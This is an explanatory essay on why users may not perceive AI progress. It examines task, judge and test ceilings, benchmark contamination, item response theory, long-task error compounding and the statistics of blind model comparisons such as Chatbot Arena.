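# Whether people can see AI progress once models exceed the difficulty of their tasks

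## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Developers report progress in artificial intelligence mainly through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can run several AI models on it and compare the results. Engineers at Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, describe each task as having three parts: a prompt, which sets the problem; an environment, such as a folder of code for the model to work in; and a grader, which scores the model's output. The announcement of a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available at the time, almost always includes benchmark scores, and these are usually higher than the old ones.

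Many people who use the models notice far less of a difference. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive Sam Altman told reporters that the models had "already saturated the chat use case". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the field, told the New Yorker that he did not hear many companies say that 2025 models were a lot more useful than 2024 models, whatever the benchmarks showed. Both remarks are consistent with the public seeing little change, but they imply different causes, which most users cannot tell apart. If chat is saturated, the models are already so good at ordinary conversation that they have little room to improve. If companies gain nothing from higher benchmark scores, either the scores are flawed or people misinterpret them.

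### Two early versions of the claim

The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote the TIME essay *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (2025) in response to a run of news stories about AI having hit a wall. His first example is a set of doctoral-level science questions, hard enough that a web search does not help. In June 2023 the best model barely beat random guessing on the hardest of them. By September 2024 OpenAI's o1 had overtaken human specialists, and three months later o3 did better still. Lovely argued that most people "won't notice this kind of improvement" because their work doesn't involve graduate-level science. In a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), he recalls writing in June 2024 that he had seen only marginal improvements since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and says he now thinks he was wrong.

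Lovely argued that AI might already be speeding up scientific research, citing a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on materials scientists. MIT later called for the paper's withdrawal, and TIME removed its reference to it. This weakens that part of his case, but his point about who notices progress doesn't depend on the paper. Lovely also concedes that everyday users still run into hallucinations (confident false statements) and basic failures of reasoning, and a chatbot that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" has room to improve on easy tasks. His claim is therefore about where models improved, and it can hold even if they had not yet mastered everyday tasks.

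In *How to think about AI progress* (2025), a Marginal Revolution blog post, the economist Tyler Cowen predicts that people will complain about a lack of AI progress and mostly be wrong. He writes that the best models already give near-perfect answers to a wide range of queries, and that those answers will not get much better. For example, "strawberry" will still have three r's in ten years. Some vague questions, such as the meaning of life, are also too loosely specified for a much better answer to exist. Hard problems remain, in the biosciences for instance, but he expects progress on them to take years to change daily life.

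In late 2025 the software engineer Sean Goedecke gave a different account in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*. The mood at GPT-5's launch was very negative, yet three months later a version of it had become his preferred model for programming. He started by asking why it had taken him months to find out that the model was good.

Goedecke asks whether anyone could tell if each new model really were as far above the last as GPT-4 was above GPT-3.5. A listener can recognize someone less capable because they lose track of the argument and contradict themselves. Someone more capable may confuse the listener, but nonsense can do the same, so the listener can't judge ability from their own confusion. Goedecke uses chess as an example. He is not a strong player and says he would lose to engines from the early 1980s. Without an objective rating, he would have seen engines go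 from laughable to unbeatable and then appear to stop improving, though modern engines have about double the rating of those early ones. Steady improvement in AI models would look the same to an observer, with quick gains until the model matches the observer's ability and a plateau immediately afterwards. Goedecke calls this an "underwhelming explanation" and admits that strong models still fail in cases that are easy to find.

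Lovely and Goedecke describe separate mechanisms. Lovely's typical user never asks a question that would produce a better answer, though they might well recognise one. Goedecke's observer does ask hard questions and gets better answers, but cannot tell that they are better.

The chess example contains both problems. A weak player who loses to every engine understands the result, but the games are too easy for the engines, so a good one and a superb one produce the same outcome. If the same player instead watches two engines play each other, without seeing the final result, and has to say whose moves are better, the problem is one of judgement. In chess, the engines can play to the end and nobody has to judge the result, but most questions that people put to a chatbot have no such result.

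### Three ceilings

A user reaches a task ceiling when a model already does their tasks so well that a better model would hardly improve the results. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) gives the example of a person who wants a taco recipe and has little use for a model that can settle open conjectures in mathematics. In testing terms, the taco request has no headroom, which is the gap between the best current score and the highest possible score.

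A person at a task ceiling is right that the new model is no better for them. The analyst Benedict Evans presses this point in a passage that the developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced in February. OpenAI describes a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them, which sounds to Evans like a way to avoid admitting that the product has no clear market fit. One can accept that the capability is real and still share his doubt that it matters much to someone with nothing hard to ask.

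A judge ceiling is the point at which the person judging can't tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. Suppose a tenant asks two models whether her landlord may keep the deposit. Both replies are clear and cite a statute, but they reach opposite conclusions. One is right, but she can't tell which from reading them, so she may prefer the shorter or friendlier one.

Economists call a product or service, such as a car repair, a credence good when buyers cannot fully verify its quality even after using it. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, applies the idea to AI services. Users can usually observe price, speed and interface, but often not reliability or the eventual consequences of an error. A judge ceiling can shift, though. Goedecke gives a model a programming task he is working on himself, so he knows the problem well enough to assess the model's solution. He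 says this takes time, which is why he needed months.

The remaining limit is the benchmark's test ceiling, which it reaches when it has too few tasks hard enough to separate the best models. Similarly, if two people can both read the bottom line of an optician's chart, the chart cannot show whose eyesight is sharper. Esposito and Zhang (2026) state in their working paper, *The Benchmark Ceiling*, that a task separates frontier models best when its difficulty is close to what those models can do. The models all succeed on a much easier task and may all fail on a much harder one.

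A test ceiling cannot by itself explain the puzzle, because scores stop climbing at the ceiling. It can even reverse the puzzle, so that users see differences the scores don't show. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on how developers test models, describes two releases from the same week of February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Their headline scores were nearly the same, but in the lecturer's view they differed in use, including in how they behaved over long tasks.

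### The rival explanation

Explanations based on ceilings depend on the models having really improved at the things people care about. They may not have, or may have improved less than we would infer from their scores.

One reason to doubt benchmark scores is contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall answers it could not have worked out. A developer can also train for a test without copying its questions, by using material that closely resembles them. Goedecke, whose chess argument supports the ceilings, also gives a reason to distrust the scores. He writes that high scores move the share prices of AI companies, and he is fairly confident that no large company releases a model until it beats competitors on some tests. If so, a model's strong published scores are weak evidence of its quality, because every new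 model from a large company has some. People who train models also worry that scores can mislead. Interconnects' *Crafting a good (reasoning) model*, a talk on model training, discusses why some models that excel on every benchmark do badly in normal use. Part of its answer is that a good developer must sometimes reject methods that raise scores but make the model worse to use.

Esposito and Zhang have a formula that helps to keep these problems apart. They write a model's score as

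$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{B}$$

where $q$ is the model's real quality, $\xi$ a systematic error, $\epsilon$ random noise, and $B$ the benchmark's power to separate models at the frontier. Contamination and training aimed at the test can raise $\xi$, so $s$ climbs while $q$ stands still. A test ceiling works through $B$: as the tasks become too easy, $B$ shrinks and the noise grows until it hides real differences in $q$. (This is a simplification. On a real test with a maximum score, the best models bunch together near the top.) The same reasoning extends to people. Someone with only easy tasks, or no means of checking the answers, is in effect a benchmark with a very low $B$.

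In a milder form of the rival explanation, the gains are real but do not carry over to most work. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* argues that developers test models on the bar exam rather than the practice of law because an exam needs little outside context and has clear right answers. Those properties also make a task easy to train on. Tests and training therefore favour the same narrow class of problems, and a model may improve a great deal within that class but hardly at all outside it. Goedecke has a similar complaint about SWE-Bench, a well-known set of programming tasks that are all in Python.

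This milder form comes close to Lovely's position. Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote in April 2026 of a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability". Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) refers to this remark in its report on divided views of the technology. In the part of the post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy gives two reasons for the dramatic gains in programming. A computer can check automatically whether a program passes its tests, which suits the way developers now train models, and business customers pay for the results. Lovely and a sceptic about transfer could both accept this explanation, but they disagree about what happens when a user brings a hard problem from a field where no automatic check exists.

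Karpathy also says that some confusion arises simply because many people formed their opinion of AI in a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. Willison adds that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than its users would expect. These people miss the progress because they have not tried the new model, not because it has exceeded the difficulty of their tasks.

People using the same model may have different experiences of it because of the harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts, which Lovely calls "scaffolding". Raffel retells Willison's story of Fable, an Anthropic model, building an elaborate system for taking screenshots of an app before fixing a small display fault with two lines of code. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with the right tools would have worked better. A gain in a benchmark score may therefore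 come from the harness, and a user without that harness will not get the same improvement.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose three people each have access to both an older and a newer model, with the same harness. The first has easy tasks whose answers are simple to check. The second has hard tasks. The third is an expert judge who compares the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and who has the knowledge and time to check them.

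| Explanation | User with easy tasks | User with hard tasks | Expert judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task ceiling | Sees almost no change | Sees a clear change | Splits evenly on easy questions, favours the newer model on hard ones |
| Judge ceiling | Sees whatever change there is | Sees a change only where failures reveal themselves, as when a program crashes | Favours the newer model where laypeople split evenly |
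| Contamination, or training aimed at tests | Sees almost no change | Sees little change | Has little preference on questions new to both models |
| Skills that do not transfer | Sees almost no change | Sees a change only on tasks that resemble the tests | Favours the newer model only on questions that resemble the tests |

Users with easy tasks are the most common source of reports about AI progress and the least useful. They would have the same experience under almost every explanation, so even a million reports of "no difference" from them would barely favour one explanation over another. Reports from users with hard tasks are more useful, provided that the tasks are new and some of them look nothing like an exam. Comparing experts with laypeople is the most direct check on the judge ceiling. If experts also see no improvement on hard, new questions, the audience's lack of knowledge cannot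 be the reason.

Without some check of that kind, defenders of the judge ceiling could answer any complaint about a new model by saying that it has exceeded the critic's ability to judge it, even if the model had not improved at all. Goedecke's months of delay suggest another test. If a model is better in ways that are hard to see, people who do demanding work with it should think more highly of it as they use it, whereas if only its scores are better, their early enthusiasm should fade. Goedecke's own opinion of GPT-5 rose, but that is one programmer's experience.

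The explanations can also all be true at once, though their relative importance can vary by task. A model might have memorized some of its test answers, improved greatly at programming and slightly at legal advice, and not improved at taco recipes.

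## What measurement theory predicts when tasks are too easy

Exam designers have long faced a similar problem, because an easy exam can't show which of two strong pupils is stronger. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate people's ability and the difficulty of tasks on one scale. Designers can use it to calculate how much of the difference in ability an exam will miss. The same calculation predicts how much improvement in AI models people with easy tasks should see.

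### Three models and two sets of tasks

The simplest member of the family is the Rasch model, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, trace to work that Georg Rasch published in 1960. Each test-taker has an ability $\theta$, each task has a difficulty $b$, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

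When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty.

Suppose a developer releases three AI models with abilities of 3, 5 and 7. A user has everyday tasks of difficulty 0, and a benchmark has tasks of difficulty 5.

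| Ability of the model | Success on user's tasks | User sees one failure in | Success on benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 21 tasks | 11.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 149 tasks | 50.0% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 1,098 tasks | 88.1% |

Each release adds the same amount of ability. The benchmark score, with no cheating, rises by 38 percentage points each time, which looks like steady progress. The user correctly observes a success rate that rises by four points and then by little more than half a point, which looks like a plateau.

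Two older models, with abilities of −1 and 1, would have succeeded on 27% and 73% of the user's tasks, so this user remembers a time when each release made an obvious difference. Goedecke attributed such a plateau to models overtaking the observer. Here the plateau appears even though the user can tell whether each answer is right, so the plateau alone can't show whether someone has reached the limit of their tasks' difficulty or of their ability to judge answers. Scores on the benchmark will also flatten, since models with abilities of 9 and 11 would score 98.2% and 99.8%.

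The "equal steps" come partly from the choice of units. They are equal because each one multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, about 7.4. Progress did slow down when measured by the share of the user's tasks that get done. The Rasch model doesn't settle which measure matters more, but it shows that a rising benchmark score and a user's impression of little progress can both be accurate for the same three models.

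### Failures are easier to compare than successes

The user's failures keep falling by a factor of about seven with each release. A user's chance of noticing depends on how many tasks they run. Someone who gives 20 tasks to the middle model and 20 to the strongest has an 86% chance of seeing no failure from either. At ten tasks a week, the middle model fails about once in 15 weeks and the strongest about once in two years. Hardly anyone could tell these rates apart from memory, and even a blind comparison would need a great many votes.

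A company that runs 10,000 such tasks a day would count about 474 daily failures with the weakest model, 67 with the middle one and 9 with the strongest. It can see the difference because it runs more trials than an individual user and records them, even if its judgement is no sharper. The difference may also change how its staff work. Somebody probably has to check every output when one in 21 fails, but when one in 1,098 fails and a failure costs little, it may be cheaper to skip the checks and repair the damage afterwards.

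### Why an easy task gives so little information

Psychometricians have an exact measure of how much one task contributes to an estimate of ability. Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, gives it for the Rasch model as

$$I = p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the chance of success. The reason is fairly simple. If $p$ is close to 1, a success was coming anyway and barely changes anyone's estimate. A little more formally, $p(1-p)$ is the slope of the Rasch curve, so it measures how much the chance of success changes when ability changes. It is also the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, which measures the noise. Information is the slope squared divided by the variance, which leaves $p(1-p)$.

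A task gives the most information, 0.25, when success and failure are equally likely. For the middle model, a benchmark task reaches that maximum and a user task gives only 0.0066, so the benchmark task gives about 38 times as much information. For the strongest model, the benchmark task gives less than the maximum, but still about 115 times as much as the user task. Winsteps' *Information*, a page from the manual of a program that fits Rasch models, notes that some computerised exams use this principle to choose questions whose difficulty suits the person taking the exam.

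Information adds up across tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. With 100 hard benchmark tasks, the standard error for the middle model is 0.2, which is small compared with the gap of 2 between one model and the next. With 100 easy user tasks, it is 1.2, and it would take about 3,800 of them to match the precision of the benchmark tasks.

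Even 1.2 is too optimistic, because that formula works badly near a perfect score. Partchev points out that someone who answers every question correctly gets an ability estimate of infinity, since a higher ability always fits a perfect score better. In nearly half of trials with 100 user tasks, the middle and strongest models would both get a perfect score, leaving no reason to prefer either.

### Easy steps in a long task

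So far each task has stood alone. Many jobs consist of a series of steps in which one mistake spoils the result, and small differences in accuracy matter much more there. If a model completes each step with probability $p$, and errors are independent, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Setting $p^n$ equal to a required success rate $s$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}$$

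At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of finishing one of about 138 steps. Near the top of the scale, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish, although in this example accuracy rises by only half a percentage point.

Now suppose the user in the worked example stops giving the model single tasks and asks for jobs made up of several such tasks, each still with difficulty 0.

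| Ability of the model | One step | Ten steps | 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 61.5% | 0.8% | 14 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 93.5% | 51.1% | 103 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 91.3% | 760 |

The results for 100 steps are close to the benchmark scores in the earlier table because, under these assumptions, a chain of 100 steps of difficulty 0 is about as hard as a single task of difficulty 5. A person can therefore leave the task ceiling by delegating more at once, without asking for anything intellectually harder.

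Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same formula and use it to argue that benchmarks of short tasks make progress look slower than it is. They then test the idea on a task that requires almost no intelligence. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word and must look up the number and add it to a running total. It has the plan and all the knowledge it needs, so it can fail only in carrying out the steps.

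They tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, so those five would have scored nearly the same on a benchmark made of single steps. Over many turns, however, the larger models kept a correct total for much longer. Even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns.

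The paper also measured how many additions newer models could do in one reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Models that answered directly managed no more than six. Among models that reason before answering, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would need an accuracy of about 99.99% per addition and Claude Sonnet 4 about 99.95%. A short test would not reveal that difference. The counts are rough, because cost limited the experimenters to between 20 and 50 trials per model. Adding numbers is also very different from office work, and Sinha and colleagues call improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

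### Errors are not independent

The same experiment contradicts the formula in one respect. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, the best Qwen3 model would have lasted 69 turns, but it lasted only 15 because its accuracy fell as the task went on. One possible cause is the growing length of the text the model has to process. Another is that the model's own earlier mistakes in that text lead it to make more, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

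To separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong totals. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Each increase in the share of errors lowered accuracy further, so mistakes add to the harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the effect of length but not that of mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept a steady accuracy even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Self-conditioning therefore doesn't affect all models, and a newer model can improve on long tasks by losing it, even if its first-step accuracy stays the same.

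METR, an organisation that tests AI models on more realistic work, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a model has a constant chance of failing in each further minute of a task. If so, its time horizon at 80% success should be about a third of its horizon at 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a larger drop, with 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50% horizons.

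Hamilton (2026) called the constant failure rate implausible and fitted a curve that lets the rate change during a task. Its shape parameter equals 1 when the rate is constant and is below 1 when the rate falls over time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his estimates as 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. With values of 0.6 to 0.9, the 50% horizon would be 3.5 to 6.6 times as long as the 80% horizon, which fits METR's measurements. Ord accepted the correction. AI models do better than his original model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

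*Within-task hazards of AI agents* explains how the average failure rate can appear to fall as a model gets further into a task, even if no single task gets safer. Suppose some tasks have risky steps and others have safe steps, each with its own constant failure rate. Among the longest tasks, nearly all the successes come from the safe kind, which pulls the average down. Running the same task many times could show whether the failure rate really falls within a task, but a single success curve drawn across different tasks can't. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, leaves out steps and treats a task's duration as a rating of its difficulty, much like a chess rating. It claims this model fits the data about as well. The simplest version is the Rasch model again, with the logarithm of the duration as the difficulty, and it makes the 80% horizon exactly a quarter of the 50%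 horizon.

Recovery matters too, but under the formula, any mistake makes the whole task fail. A programmer who mistypes a variable name usually finds out and corrects it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the formula only as a baseline. In its own model of long tasks, success depends mainly on how often a system detects an error and recovers. In 2,518 recorded runs that the paper cites, models often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. A good harness can help. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model computed a checksum in a run of 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones. The system made the arithmetic reliable by repeating the basic operations and comparing the answers.

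*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such work, concludes that independent errors are a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption, and that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong. That seems fair. Small gains per step can produce large gains on long tasks, as the running-total experiment shows, but the formula can't predict how many steps a particular model will manage. METR's figures also suggest that people who need reliable results will see the benefit later than the formula implies. If a model's 50% horizon has just reached the length of their tasks, its 80% horizon needs another 2 to 2.5 doublings to reach that length, compared with 1.6 if errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate.

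### What changes when the assumptions fail

The worked example also assumes that ability has a single dimension, that the user's tasks never change, and that the user is a perfect judge.

Chen and colleagues describe versions of item response theory in which each test-taker has several abilities and each task draws on them in different proportions. Suppose the benchmark depends on mathematics and the user's tasks on writing. If only mathematical ability rises from 3 to 7, the benchmark score climbs from 11.9% to 88.1% as before, while the user's success rate stays at 95.3%. To somebody with 20 tasks, this looks much like a task ceiling. The company with 10,000 tasks a day could tell the difference, because its failures would stay at 474 a day instead of falling to 9. A careful count of failures on easy work can therefore distinguish a task ceiling from skills that do not transfer, which casual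 reports cannot do. Failures such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry" mean that either models have separate abilities that improve at different rates, or some tasks that people find easy are not easy for a model.

Even a few hard tasks make a large difference to how much improvement a user sees. If one task in ten has difficulty 5 and the rest have difficulty 0, overall success rises from 86.9% with the weakest model to 94.4% with the middle one and 98.7% with the strongest. The gain from the middle model to the strongest is then 4.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 when all the tasks are easy. People may also attempt harder tasks as models improve. Someone who raises the difficulty of their requests by 2 with every release will succeed 95.3% of the time with all three models. They may well complain that the newest model fails as often as ever, and they would be right, although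 the previous model would have failed on 27% of the requests they now make.

An imperfect judge changes the results on hard tasks most. Let $c$ be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and $f$ the share of right answers that she rejects by mistake. She then approves of a fraction $1 - c + p(c - f)$ of all answers, so if $c$ and $f$ stay the same from one model to the next,

$$\text{apparent gain} = (c - f) \times \text{real gain}$$

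A judge who catches one wrong answer in five and never rejects a right one would approve 82%, 90% and 98% of the three models' answers to the benchmark tasks, so each real gain of 38 points would look like a gain of about 8. If she rejected right and wrong answers equally often, she would see no gain, however large the real one was.

But $c$ and $f$ may change as models improve. A stronger model may give more correct answers that the judge can't follow, which raises $f$ and can make a better model look worse. The judge's errors can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose the new model is right on half of the benchmark tasks, like its predecessor, but writes its wrong answers more persuasively, so that the judge rejects 20% of them instead of 50%. If she approves every correct answer, her overall approval rate rises from 75% to 90% even though the new model is no more accurate.

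## Blind comparisons of older and newer models

Casual reports about a new model reflect the user's expectations and memory as well as the model's quality. A blind comparison avoids both problems by giving two models the same prompt and having a voter choose between their answers without knowing which model wrote which. The win rate is the share of votes for one model, and the preference margin is the distance between that share and one half. For example, a model that wins 56% of the votes has a margin of 0.06.

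The results of a blind comparison depend heavily on the choice of prompts and voters, because hiding the models' names doesn't make voters better judges or reveal differences that the prompts don't bring out. Two tests of the same model from February 2025 show the effect of that choice.

### GPT-4.5 against its predecessor

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it was released. Andrej Karpathy, who tried it before release, wrote that it had ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4 (Willison, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, 2025). It scored well above GPT-4o on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports 71.4% for GPT-4.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4o on hard science questions, 62.5% and 38.2% on short factual questions, and 36.7% and 9.3% on competition mathematics.

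OpenAI also ran a comparison in which human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers 63.2% of the time on professional queries, 57.0% on everyday queries and 56.8% on creative ones, according to the labels in DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5*. The company was testing its own product, and its announcement gives neither the number of testers nor a margin of error. Still, the differences between the three kinds of query are roughly what you would expect from a task ceiling, with the largest margin on professional work.

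A win rate of 57% could mean that GPT-4.5's answer was visibly better on 14% of everyday queries and the testers guessed on the rest. It could also mean that they had a clear preference every time and liked the older model's answer on 43% of the queries. A task ceiling would produce a lot of guessing, while two models with different strengths would produce clear but divided preferences. In *On GPT-4.5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz wanted to see the test repeated with an "about the same" button, which would help to distinguish these cases. He also quotes the podcaster Nathan Labenz, who recalled that the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only 70 to 30. Many people remember GPT-4 as an obvious leap, so a win rate of 63% may be less disappointing than it looks.

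Karpathy used X to ask people to vote on answers from GPT-4.5 and an older model to five humorous prompts. The older model won four of the five. Karpathy called the older model GPT-4, while Willison identifies it as GPT-4o, a later model. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* gives GPT-4.5's share of the vote on the first three questions as 56%, 43% and 35%.

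Five prompts are very few. Even if GPT-4.5 wrote the more popular answer to 57% of such prompts, it would win at most one out of five about 11% of the time. More voters would hardly have helped, because they would all have judged the same five pairs of answers. The voters were also people who happened to see the poll. The prompts tested only humour, so the result has little bearing on whether GPT-4.5 was better at science or law.

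Karpathy preferred GPT-4.5 on all five questions. TBPN Digest (2025) reports that he attributed the disagreement to "high taste", meaning that he noticed a sharper insult or a more sophisticated rhyme scheme that casual voters missed. This explanation applies the judge ceiling to jokes and might be true, but Karpathy had set up the test and presumably knew which answers came from the newer model. Mowshowitz also took the test and sided with the majority on four of the five questions, though in three of those he thought both answers were bad. He believes that taste is real, but warns on thezvi that the idea can become circular if taste just means whatever people with taste prefer. A blind vote by comedy writers chosen in advance could test the claim. If they agreed with one another and favoured GPT-4.5, Karpathy's explanation would be much more plausible.

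GPT-4.5 did better with voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site with a far wider range of prompts. Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reported that it topped several of the site's rankings soon after release. These rankings are better evidence than a five-prompt poll, though they compare GPT-4.5 with all the models on the site, not just its predecessor.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4o

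In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many users complained that it restored the old model as an option a day later. An anonymous developer then built a website where people could compare the two blind. According to VentureBeat, visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, saw a pair of answers in each, and learned at the end which model they had preferred. The prompts ranged from creative writing to technical problems. Among people who posted their results on social media, a slight majority preferred GPT-5.

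The developer used a version of GPT-5 that answers without reasoning first, and told both models to write short, unformatted answers so that they wouldn't be too easy to recognise. These choices made the comparison fairer but left out much of what was new. For example, the 80% fall in factual errors that VentureBeat cites applies to GPT-5's reasoning mode, which the test didn't use. The test compared the models' chat styles more than the best that each could do.

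Voters chose whether to take part and whether to post their results. People with surprising or satisfying results may have been more likely to post them, and nobody published a total for everyone who voted. Individual results are also very noisy. Someone picking at random would favour one model by 12 to 8 or more about half the time after 20 rounds, and would always favour one model after five.

Even a perfect count would have measured what people liked, which isn't always what a developer is trying to improve. OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less flattering. VentureBeat reports that developers and other technical users often preferred its directness, while people who wanted emotional support or a creative companion often preferred GPT-4o. A change that one group considers an improvement can lose votes from another, so an overall figure near 50% may hide strong preferences on both sides.

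### How many votes a comparison needs

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, works out how large a blind comparison has to be. Write the preference margin as $\delta = p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is the share of votes for one model after leaving out ties. With $n$ independent votes, chance moves the measured share by about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, its standard error. Researchers commonly want no more than a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and a 90% chance of finding one that is. For this, the margin must be about 3.24 standard errors, which gives

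$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Lee's example is a model with a win rate of 56%. Its margin is 0.06, so a reliable test needs about 731 votes. Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the number of votes. The same rule gives these figures for the earlier comparisons:

| Comparison | Newer model's win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 against GPT-3.5, as Labenz recalled it | 70% | 66 |
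| GPT-4.5 against GPT-4o, professional queries | 63.2% | 151 |
| GPT-4.5 against GPT-4o, everyday queries | 57.0% | 537 |
| GPT-4.5 against GPT-4o, creative queries | 56.8% | 569 |

Ordinary users don't run 537 blind comparisons. Someone who tried 20 everyday prompts would have about an 8% chance of reaching a statistically clear preference for GPT-4.5, even if its true win rate were 57%. They might well report that the two models are the same because they hadn't tried enough prompts. Lee similarly argues that when a formal study finds no difference, the test often lacked the statistical power to detect one, and the result is not evidence that the models are equal.

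The rule also assumes that the votes are independent. Lee calculates that with a margin of 0.05, a correlation of 0.001 between votes can raise the number of votes needed from about 1,050 to more than 10,000. Unlike Karpathy's poll, Arena largely avoids this problem, because almost every vote on a given pair of models concerns a different prompt.

Lee checked how often margins are small in 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 votes, not counting ties. Six pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less, and detecting the difference in a typical one of those six would take about 506 votes. The median margin was 0.32, a win rate of 82%, which 26 votes are enough to detect. The sample therefore doesn't support the claim in Lee's abstract that most comparisons have small margins. Lee's explanation is that pairs with a clear difference tend to attract more votes. The sample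 was a mixture of model pairs, not a series of successive releases, so the 17.6% doesn't measure how often an upgrade is hard to notice.

Small margins were more common on BigCodeArena, where voters can run the programs the models write, with 27 of 66 pairs having margins of 0.10 or less. Being able to check an answer evidently doesn't guarantee a clear preference, perhaps because voters also care about how a program looks and how easy it is to use, or because the models were close in ability.

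### What the rule implies for easy tasks

The Rasch example in the previous section had models with abilities 3, 5 and 7, easy tasks of difficulty 0 and hard tasks of difficulty 5. Suppose voters can always tell a right answer from a wrong one and care about nothing else. When both answers are right or both wrong, voters pick one at random or report a tie.

| Abilities of the two models | Tasks | Votes needed if voters guess | Comparisons needed if they report ties |
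|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | Easy | About 6,300 | About 340 |
| 5 and 7 | Easy | About 315,000 | About 2,400 |
| 3 and 5, or 5 and 7 | Hard | About 73 | About 36 |

On easy tasks, the models with abilities 3 and 5 are both right so often that the better one wins only 52% of the votes if voters guess when the answers are equally good. If voters report ties instead, about 95% of comparisons are ties, but the better model wins 88% of the rest. On hard tasks, half the comparisons are ties, and the better model again wins 88% of the rest.

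The two figures of 88% match because, in the Rasch model, difficulty cancels out when exactly one of the two models succeeds. The odds that the stronger one succeeded then depend only on the difference in ability, and a difference of 2 gives odds of about 7.4 to 1. Easy tasks make such cases rare but don't change these odds. Guesses on the other tasks add noise that obscures these few cases, so a tie button greatly reduces the number of votes needed.

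The table's figures are approximate. Lee's rule is rough at large margins. At a win rate of 88%, it gives 18 votes, while an exact calculation gives 15. Imperfect judges make a bigger difference. If the voters who guess caught only one wrong answer in five, like the judge in the previous section, they would need about 1,800 votes on hard tasks instead of 73.

Real voters also report fewer ties than the ideal voters in the example. Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4% among the well-sampled Arena pairs and 21.1% among those with small margins. Either Arena's prompts were much harder than the easy tasks in the example, or voters often preferred one of two correct answers for some other reason. Lee groups ties by how close the models are, not by how hard the prompts are, so the figures don't show which explanation is right.

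### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, and called LMArena until January 2026) enter their own prompts, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. By April 11, 2026, they had cast 5,781,909 votes on 339 text models, according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026). Spread evenly, those votes would give each of the roughly 57,000 possible pairs only about 100, too few to detect a 56% win rate. Arena therefore has to combine results from different pairs.

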